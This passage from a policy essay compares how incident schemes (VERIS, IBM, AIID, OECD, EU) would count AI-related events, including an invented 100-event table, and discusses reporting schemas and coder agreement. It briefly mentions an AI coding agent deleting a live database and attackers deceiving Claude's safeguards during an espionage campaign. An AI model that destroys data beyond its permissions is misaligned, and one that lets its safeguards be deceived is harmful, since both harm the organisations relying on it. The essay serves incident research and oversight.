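| Driver-assistance crash | Not counted: no data at risk | Not counted: no information asset compromised | Unclear: the system may not have contributed | Unclear: the system may not have contributed | Not counted: vehicle rules apply | Not counted: no frontier model involved |
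| Deepfake payment fraud | Unclear: attackers used AI, but perhaps put no records at risk | Counted: deceiving staff is a "social" action | Counted: malicious use of AI | Counted: "use" led to financial loss | Not counted: the AI worked as intended | Not counted: loss below $1 billion |
| Pasted source code | Counted: a security incident involving shadow AI | Unclear: misuse, but perhaps no compromise | Not counted: no known harm | Not counted: a hazard at most | Not counted: no malfunction | Not counted: none of the four listed events |

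None of the seven events counts under all six schemes, and neither law clearly covers any of them. The espionage campaign counts under four schemes, more than any other event.

The same four events qualify under both VERIS and the OECD's definition. But VERIS has no action field for AI, so an analyst searching Verizon's records for AI incidents might find none of them. The Replit deletion would also be missing from Verizon's breach figures, because no outsider saw the data.

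The OECD would count the Drift theft and the AIID would not, because the OECD accepts harm that AI causes "indirectly". An AIID editor could argue for including it, since Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to cover its databases and interfaces, and Drift's stored tokens were arguably part of the system. But Atherton and McGregor also require the AI component itself to have helped cause the harm, and the chatbot did not.

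The deepfake fraud counts as an incident under schemes that define incidents by harm. IBM's survey covers breaches of records, so it might leave out a company that lost $25 million but no customer data. The fraud does not fit the EU's definition, which requires a fault in the AI system, because the deepfake tool had none.

Only IBM clearly counts the pasted source code. If the chatbot showed the code to a stranger months later, the case would count as a breach under VERIS and probably as an incident under the AIID and OECD rules, even though the employee had done nothing different.

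### One hundred invented events

All the numbers in this example are invented. The example assumes that the people running each scheme learn of every event and that IBM's respondents treat any product with a chatbot as AI.

| Event | Number | IBM's three measures | AIID | OECD incidents | EU high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee pastes confidential data into an unapproved chatbot, with no known harm | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
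| A thief uses a stolen token or an open cloud server to take data from an AI product | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| A deepfake payment fraud puts no records at risk | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| An AI error causes modest harm, such as a false citation in court | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| A researcher finds an AI flaw before anyone exploits it | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An intruder uses an AI agent to steal data from ordinary systems | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
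| A high-risk system malfunctions and causes serious harm | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **100** | **55** | **38** | **58** | **3** |
| **Largest category** | | Pasted data (55%) | Deepfake fraud (42%) | Ordinary theft (34%) | Serious malfunction (100%) |

IBM's total and the OECD's differ by only three, but the two counts share only 25 events, so neither confirms the other. If the OECD added its hazards, its total would rise to 100 and pasted data would become its largest category too.

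In practice, the AIID would mainly record events that reached the press. If journalists covered 12 of the 16 frauds, four of the 14 errors, one of the five AI-assisted intrusions and all three serious malfunctions, the AIID would contain 20 incidents, and deepfake fraud would make up 60% of them instead of 42%.

### How the count changes priorities

An official who saw only one of these columns could reasonably choose staff training, fraud prevention, better access controls or stricter product checks, depending on which column it was. Even IBM's real figures alone support two different responses, since the 21% total is a reason to spend more on AI security in general, while the breakdown by cause is a reason to focus on access control and cloud settings.

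*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested how much priorities depend on the source of evidence. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. The analysis compared an expert ranking of 20 risks to applications built on language models with a ranking based on recorded incidents:

| Risk | Rank by experts | Rank by incidents |
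|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 |
| Persistent memory poisoning (corrupting what an AI system remembers between sessions) | 4 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Weaponized abuse of language models | 17 | 8 |

The two rankings had an agreement score of only 0.20, where 0 means chance agreement. The uncertainty interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so they may agree no better than chance. The incident ranks are also rough, and prompt injection could rank anywhere from 4th to 18th.

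The experts may overrate unusual attacks, or the incident data may miss them. EchoLeak shows how the data could miss them, because a serious flaw of this kind can exist for months without a known victim. A security team should therefore be careful about dropping prompt injection from its plans just because few incidents mention it.

Rules that count only harmful events also miss incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If the hospital had recorded only major harm, it would have left out more than 99% of these reports. Nobody knows whether the ratio is similar for AI, and a law that covers only serious harm will not produce the data needed to find out.

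Mengesha and colleagues note that counts based on news stories over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or widely spread harm, so a government that relied on those counts could neglect it.

### A broad definition or separate regulators

One proposed reform is a single broad definition. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 25870 includes events that could cause harm, so it would cover the pasted source code. It would also cover EchoLeak if finding a flaw counts as an event. Few events would be missed, and officials would have one place to look.

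A national database has some support in the US. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported that the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, had called for one. The Center for Data Innovation, the Federation of American Scientists and Stanford's AI institute have also supported one.

A broad definition can include events only loosely connected to AI. The AIAAIC Repository lists smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene object that no AI application produced the smog. Residents have good reason to complain about it, but a regulator could not tell what to fix from a total that combines smog, fraud and undiscovered software flaws.

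Others would keep narrow categories and leave each to the people who already deal with it. McGregor argues that "AI" is too broad to approach as a whole, since people can use or misuse it for anything. He wants many organisations to run databases for different purposes and share their data. He also urges people to name the type of incident, such as an AI security incident or an AI misuse incident. Raunak and Cihon report that NIST plans a separate workstream for each of their two categories.

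Wei and Heim give a practical reason for the split. Publishing a security flaw can help attackers, whereas other developers can learn from a safety problem only if somebody shares it. They add that developers can patch security flaws more easily than unsafe behaviour, which a model may repeat. This second reason is weaker for prompt injection, a security problem that developers can't reliably eliminate either.

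The main danger with narrow categories is that some events fit none of them. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted encrypted data from breach reporting, so companies did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI incident could similarly go uncounted if the AI regulator considers it too ordinary and the cybersecurity agency considers it too unusual.

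A shared entry point for reports would reduce this risk. The US Coast Guard runs the National Response Center, which takes reports of environmental damage, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the responsible agency. With a similar center for AI, people could report an incident once, without first deciding whether the incident was a security failure or a product defect.

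### One record with separate fields

A third approach would record each event once, with separate fields for AI's role, intent, cause, harm and exposure:

| Field | Drift theft | Espionage campaign | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's role | Merely present | Attacker's tool | A source of the harm |
| Intent | Deliberate | Deliberate | Accidental |
| Cause | Stolen tokens | Deceived safeguards and ordinary weaknesses at the victims | The agent's commands, its permissions and a shared database |
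| Harm | Stolen customer data | Stolen data at a handful of organisations | Temporary loss of data |
| Exposure | Organisations that had connected Drift to their data | Attempts to misuse Claude, number unknown | Agents able to change live data, number unknown |

Analysts could then apply their own rules. Someone studying attacks on AI would select records in which AI was the target, while someone studying unreliable models would select accidents in which AI was a source of harm. This seems the best of the three approaches because people can share data without first agreeing on a definition, though the database would still have to accept a wide range of events.

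Exposure is the hardest field to fill in because it describes everyone who could have had the same incident, and a victim can't supply that number. Mengesha and colleagues suggest specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For example, one could count how many of the companies that let coding agents change live databases lose data in a year.

The developer could publish usage figures every few months, and analysts could link them to the incident records. If plausible estimates still differed by more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues would decline to give a trend, which is better than treating a lack of data as evidence of safety.

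### The proposed schemas and standards

Agarwal and Nene propose a schema with 26 public fields and four private ones that mostly describe the person submitting the report. They compared the public fields with those in two existing databases. The AIID had seven of the 26 and AIAAIC had 18, but only five were in both: the ID, title, date, developer and deployer. Neither had a field for severity or cause.

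The comparison slightly understates what the AIID holds, because its optional taxonomies record causes and types of harm for some incidents. Merging the two databases is still difficult, since a researcher could match names and dates but would have to reread the reports to compare causes.

The schema is strong on harm, with eight separate types, but would not support every comparison in the invented example:

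| Field | Agarwal and Nene's schema | OECD reporting framework |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role | No separate field | Mandatory |
| Intent | No separate field | Only within broader questions about misuse |
| Cause | Yes | Optional questions about the training data, the model and interactions between systems |
| Harm | Eight types, plus severity | Type and severity mandatory |
| Exposure | No | Optional, from a pilot project to widespread deployment |

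The OECD's exposure field comes from Perset and colleagues. It would distinguish a trial in one office from a product in many countries, but would not give the number of uses.

Agarwal and Nene also propose categories for telecoms networks and other critical digital infrastructure. Their four causes of failure are AI misconfiguration, errors in predictive maintenance, security vulnerabilities and human errors. If a criminal used a cloned voice to trick a phone company's staff, the incident would not fit any of these causes well, because the AI worked as the criminal intended.

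India has since adopted a standard on the same subject. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* described a government plan for a central database that would record the AI application, cause, location, sector and severity of each incident. The Gazette of India (2026) lists a schema and taxonomy for such a database, TEC 57090:2025, as an official standard from April 2026. Agarwal works at the government centre that issued the standard, and the standard's title closely matches the paper's, so the standard probably grew out of that work.

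The notice gives the schema official status but does not require anyone to report incidents. India is also promoting the idea abroad. An ITU page (2026) lists an Indian proposal, dated June 2026, to revise a draft recommendation on incident databases for cable networks.

The international standard starts from the OECD's framework. According to Garris, the OECD asked the standards bodies ISO and IEC to develop the standard, and the working draft had 36 data elements in May 2026. He gave October 2027 as the target date. The list is meant to be the minimum needed to describe an incident and to remain compatible with the OECD's 29 criteria.

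The draft does not cover who must report, to whom, or which events qualify, so it would not make national totals comparable. It would still be a considerable improvement, because it would make individual records easier to compare.

Wei and Heim deal with the questions that the standard leaves out. They studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and identified seven choices that the designer of a reporting system has to make:

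- whether its goal is learning or accountability
- who submits and receives reports
- whether it covers safety, security or rights
- how close an event must come to harm
- whether reporting is mandatory
- who learns the reporter's identity
- what happens after a report arrives

The fourth choice would resolve much of the disagreement about EchoLeak and the pasted source code. Wei and Heim distinguish between a hazard, a situation that exposes people to the hazard, a near miss and actual harm. A record could state which stage an event had reached, and an editor could update the record if the event later caused harm.

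In 2025, CSET also proposed mandatory reports covering the type of incident, the harm, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the proposal includes near misses and asks for more technical documents than the European Commission does, such as developers' published model documentation. The Commission mostly wants to identify the product and get a first idea of what went wrong. Both approaches make sense, but a report with enough detail to start an investigation may have too little for a study of causes.

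### Whether coders agree

Separate fields are useful only if two people who read the same evidence fill them in similarly. Researchers often measure this with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Popchanovska and colleagues provide a good example of why this matters. Two annotators labelled 300 records about responses to AI incidents, and agreed on about 97% of the records for each of these labels:

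- **Incident investigation:** both annotators used it for 46 records, and only one did for another 10. Kappa was (0.967 − 0.718) ÷ (1 − 0.718) = 0.88.
- **Conflict-of-interest protections:** both used it for one record, and only one did for another nine. Kappa was (0.970 − 0.964) ÷ (1 − 0.964) = 0.17.

The second label was so rare that two people could agree nearly every time by hardly ever using it. A field for rare events, such as stolen model weights, could have the same problem. Anyone who publishes a new schema should therefore report kappa for each field, not just overall percentage agreement.

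Coders agree more when the question is narrow and they have good information. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted technical failures in AI services into four root causes and reached a kappa of 0.89, though the check covered only 31 incidents. They had tested and revised their rulebook first, and presumably knew the systems well.

Outsiders find it harder to classify an incident's cause than its harm. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently classified 150 AI incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for how the system had failed. One would expect this if public reports describe the victim better than the software.

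In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three coders applied open-ended tags to five AI security incidents. Their average overlap, meaning the tags they shared divided by all the tags they used, was 0.71. ChatGPT's overlap with the human coders was about 0.55, though language models have improved greatly since then.

Paeth and colleagues found that definitions and examples reduced the differences between CSET's annotators but did not remove them, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. Severity may be especially hard to judge, since agreement between the two experts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's small pilot was only 0.31.

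A form could avoid some of this by recording facts before judgements. Two coders are more likely to agree on whether someone went to hospital than on whether the harm was "serious". Outsiders should also be able to mark a cause as unknown. These studies offer much less evidence on whether coders agree on AI's role or on exposure, so regulators should test those fields before making them compulsory.

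### Would more fields mean fewer reports?

Extra questions take time, and hospital research suggests that this discourages reporting. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* reviewed the barriers identified in earlier studies. Problems with the reporting process came up 110 times, most often the time a report took (29) and its complexity (28). In *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, staff at three South African hospitals described the form as long and complicated, and said that healthcare workers often didn't report incidents.

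But a shorter form solves only part of the problem. In the *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents’ experience with and barriers to incident reporting*, 45% of the junior doctors cited the time a report took, while 32% did not know which incidents to report. Among those who had never reported an incident, the two problems were about equally common, with 1,208 citing the time and 1,212 not knowing the criteria. A clear inclusion rule might therefore help new reporters as much as a shorter form would. Some of the South African staff complained that their form had too little space, and attached an extra page.

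The person who reports an incident doesn't have to fill in every field. Wei and Heim suggest that companies could send a short notice soon after discovering a serious incident and add details later. A victim could describe what happened in a few sentences, and a trained analyst could fill in AI's role, intent and cause. CSET recommends an independent agency to investigate facts that are unknown when the first report arrives.

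CSET's taxonomy for the AIID has 70 criteria and the GMF taxonomy has 18, according to Perset and colleagues, yet each covered only about a quarter of the database in 2024. The shorter taxonomy did not cover more incidents, so the number of fields was probably not the main obstacle. A regulator could start with a few essential fields and pay analysts to complete the rest for serious cases and a random sample of the others.

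For companies, legal risk and a lack of incentives probably matter more than the length of the form. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for US aviation that has received more than two million reports since 1975. The aviation regulator generally can't use these reports to punish the people who file them. NASA runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers could be just as reluctant to join a voluntary system, even if its form had only five questions.
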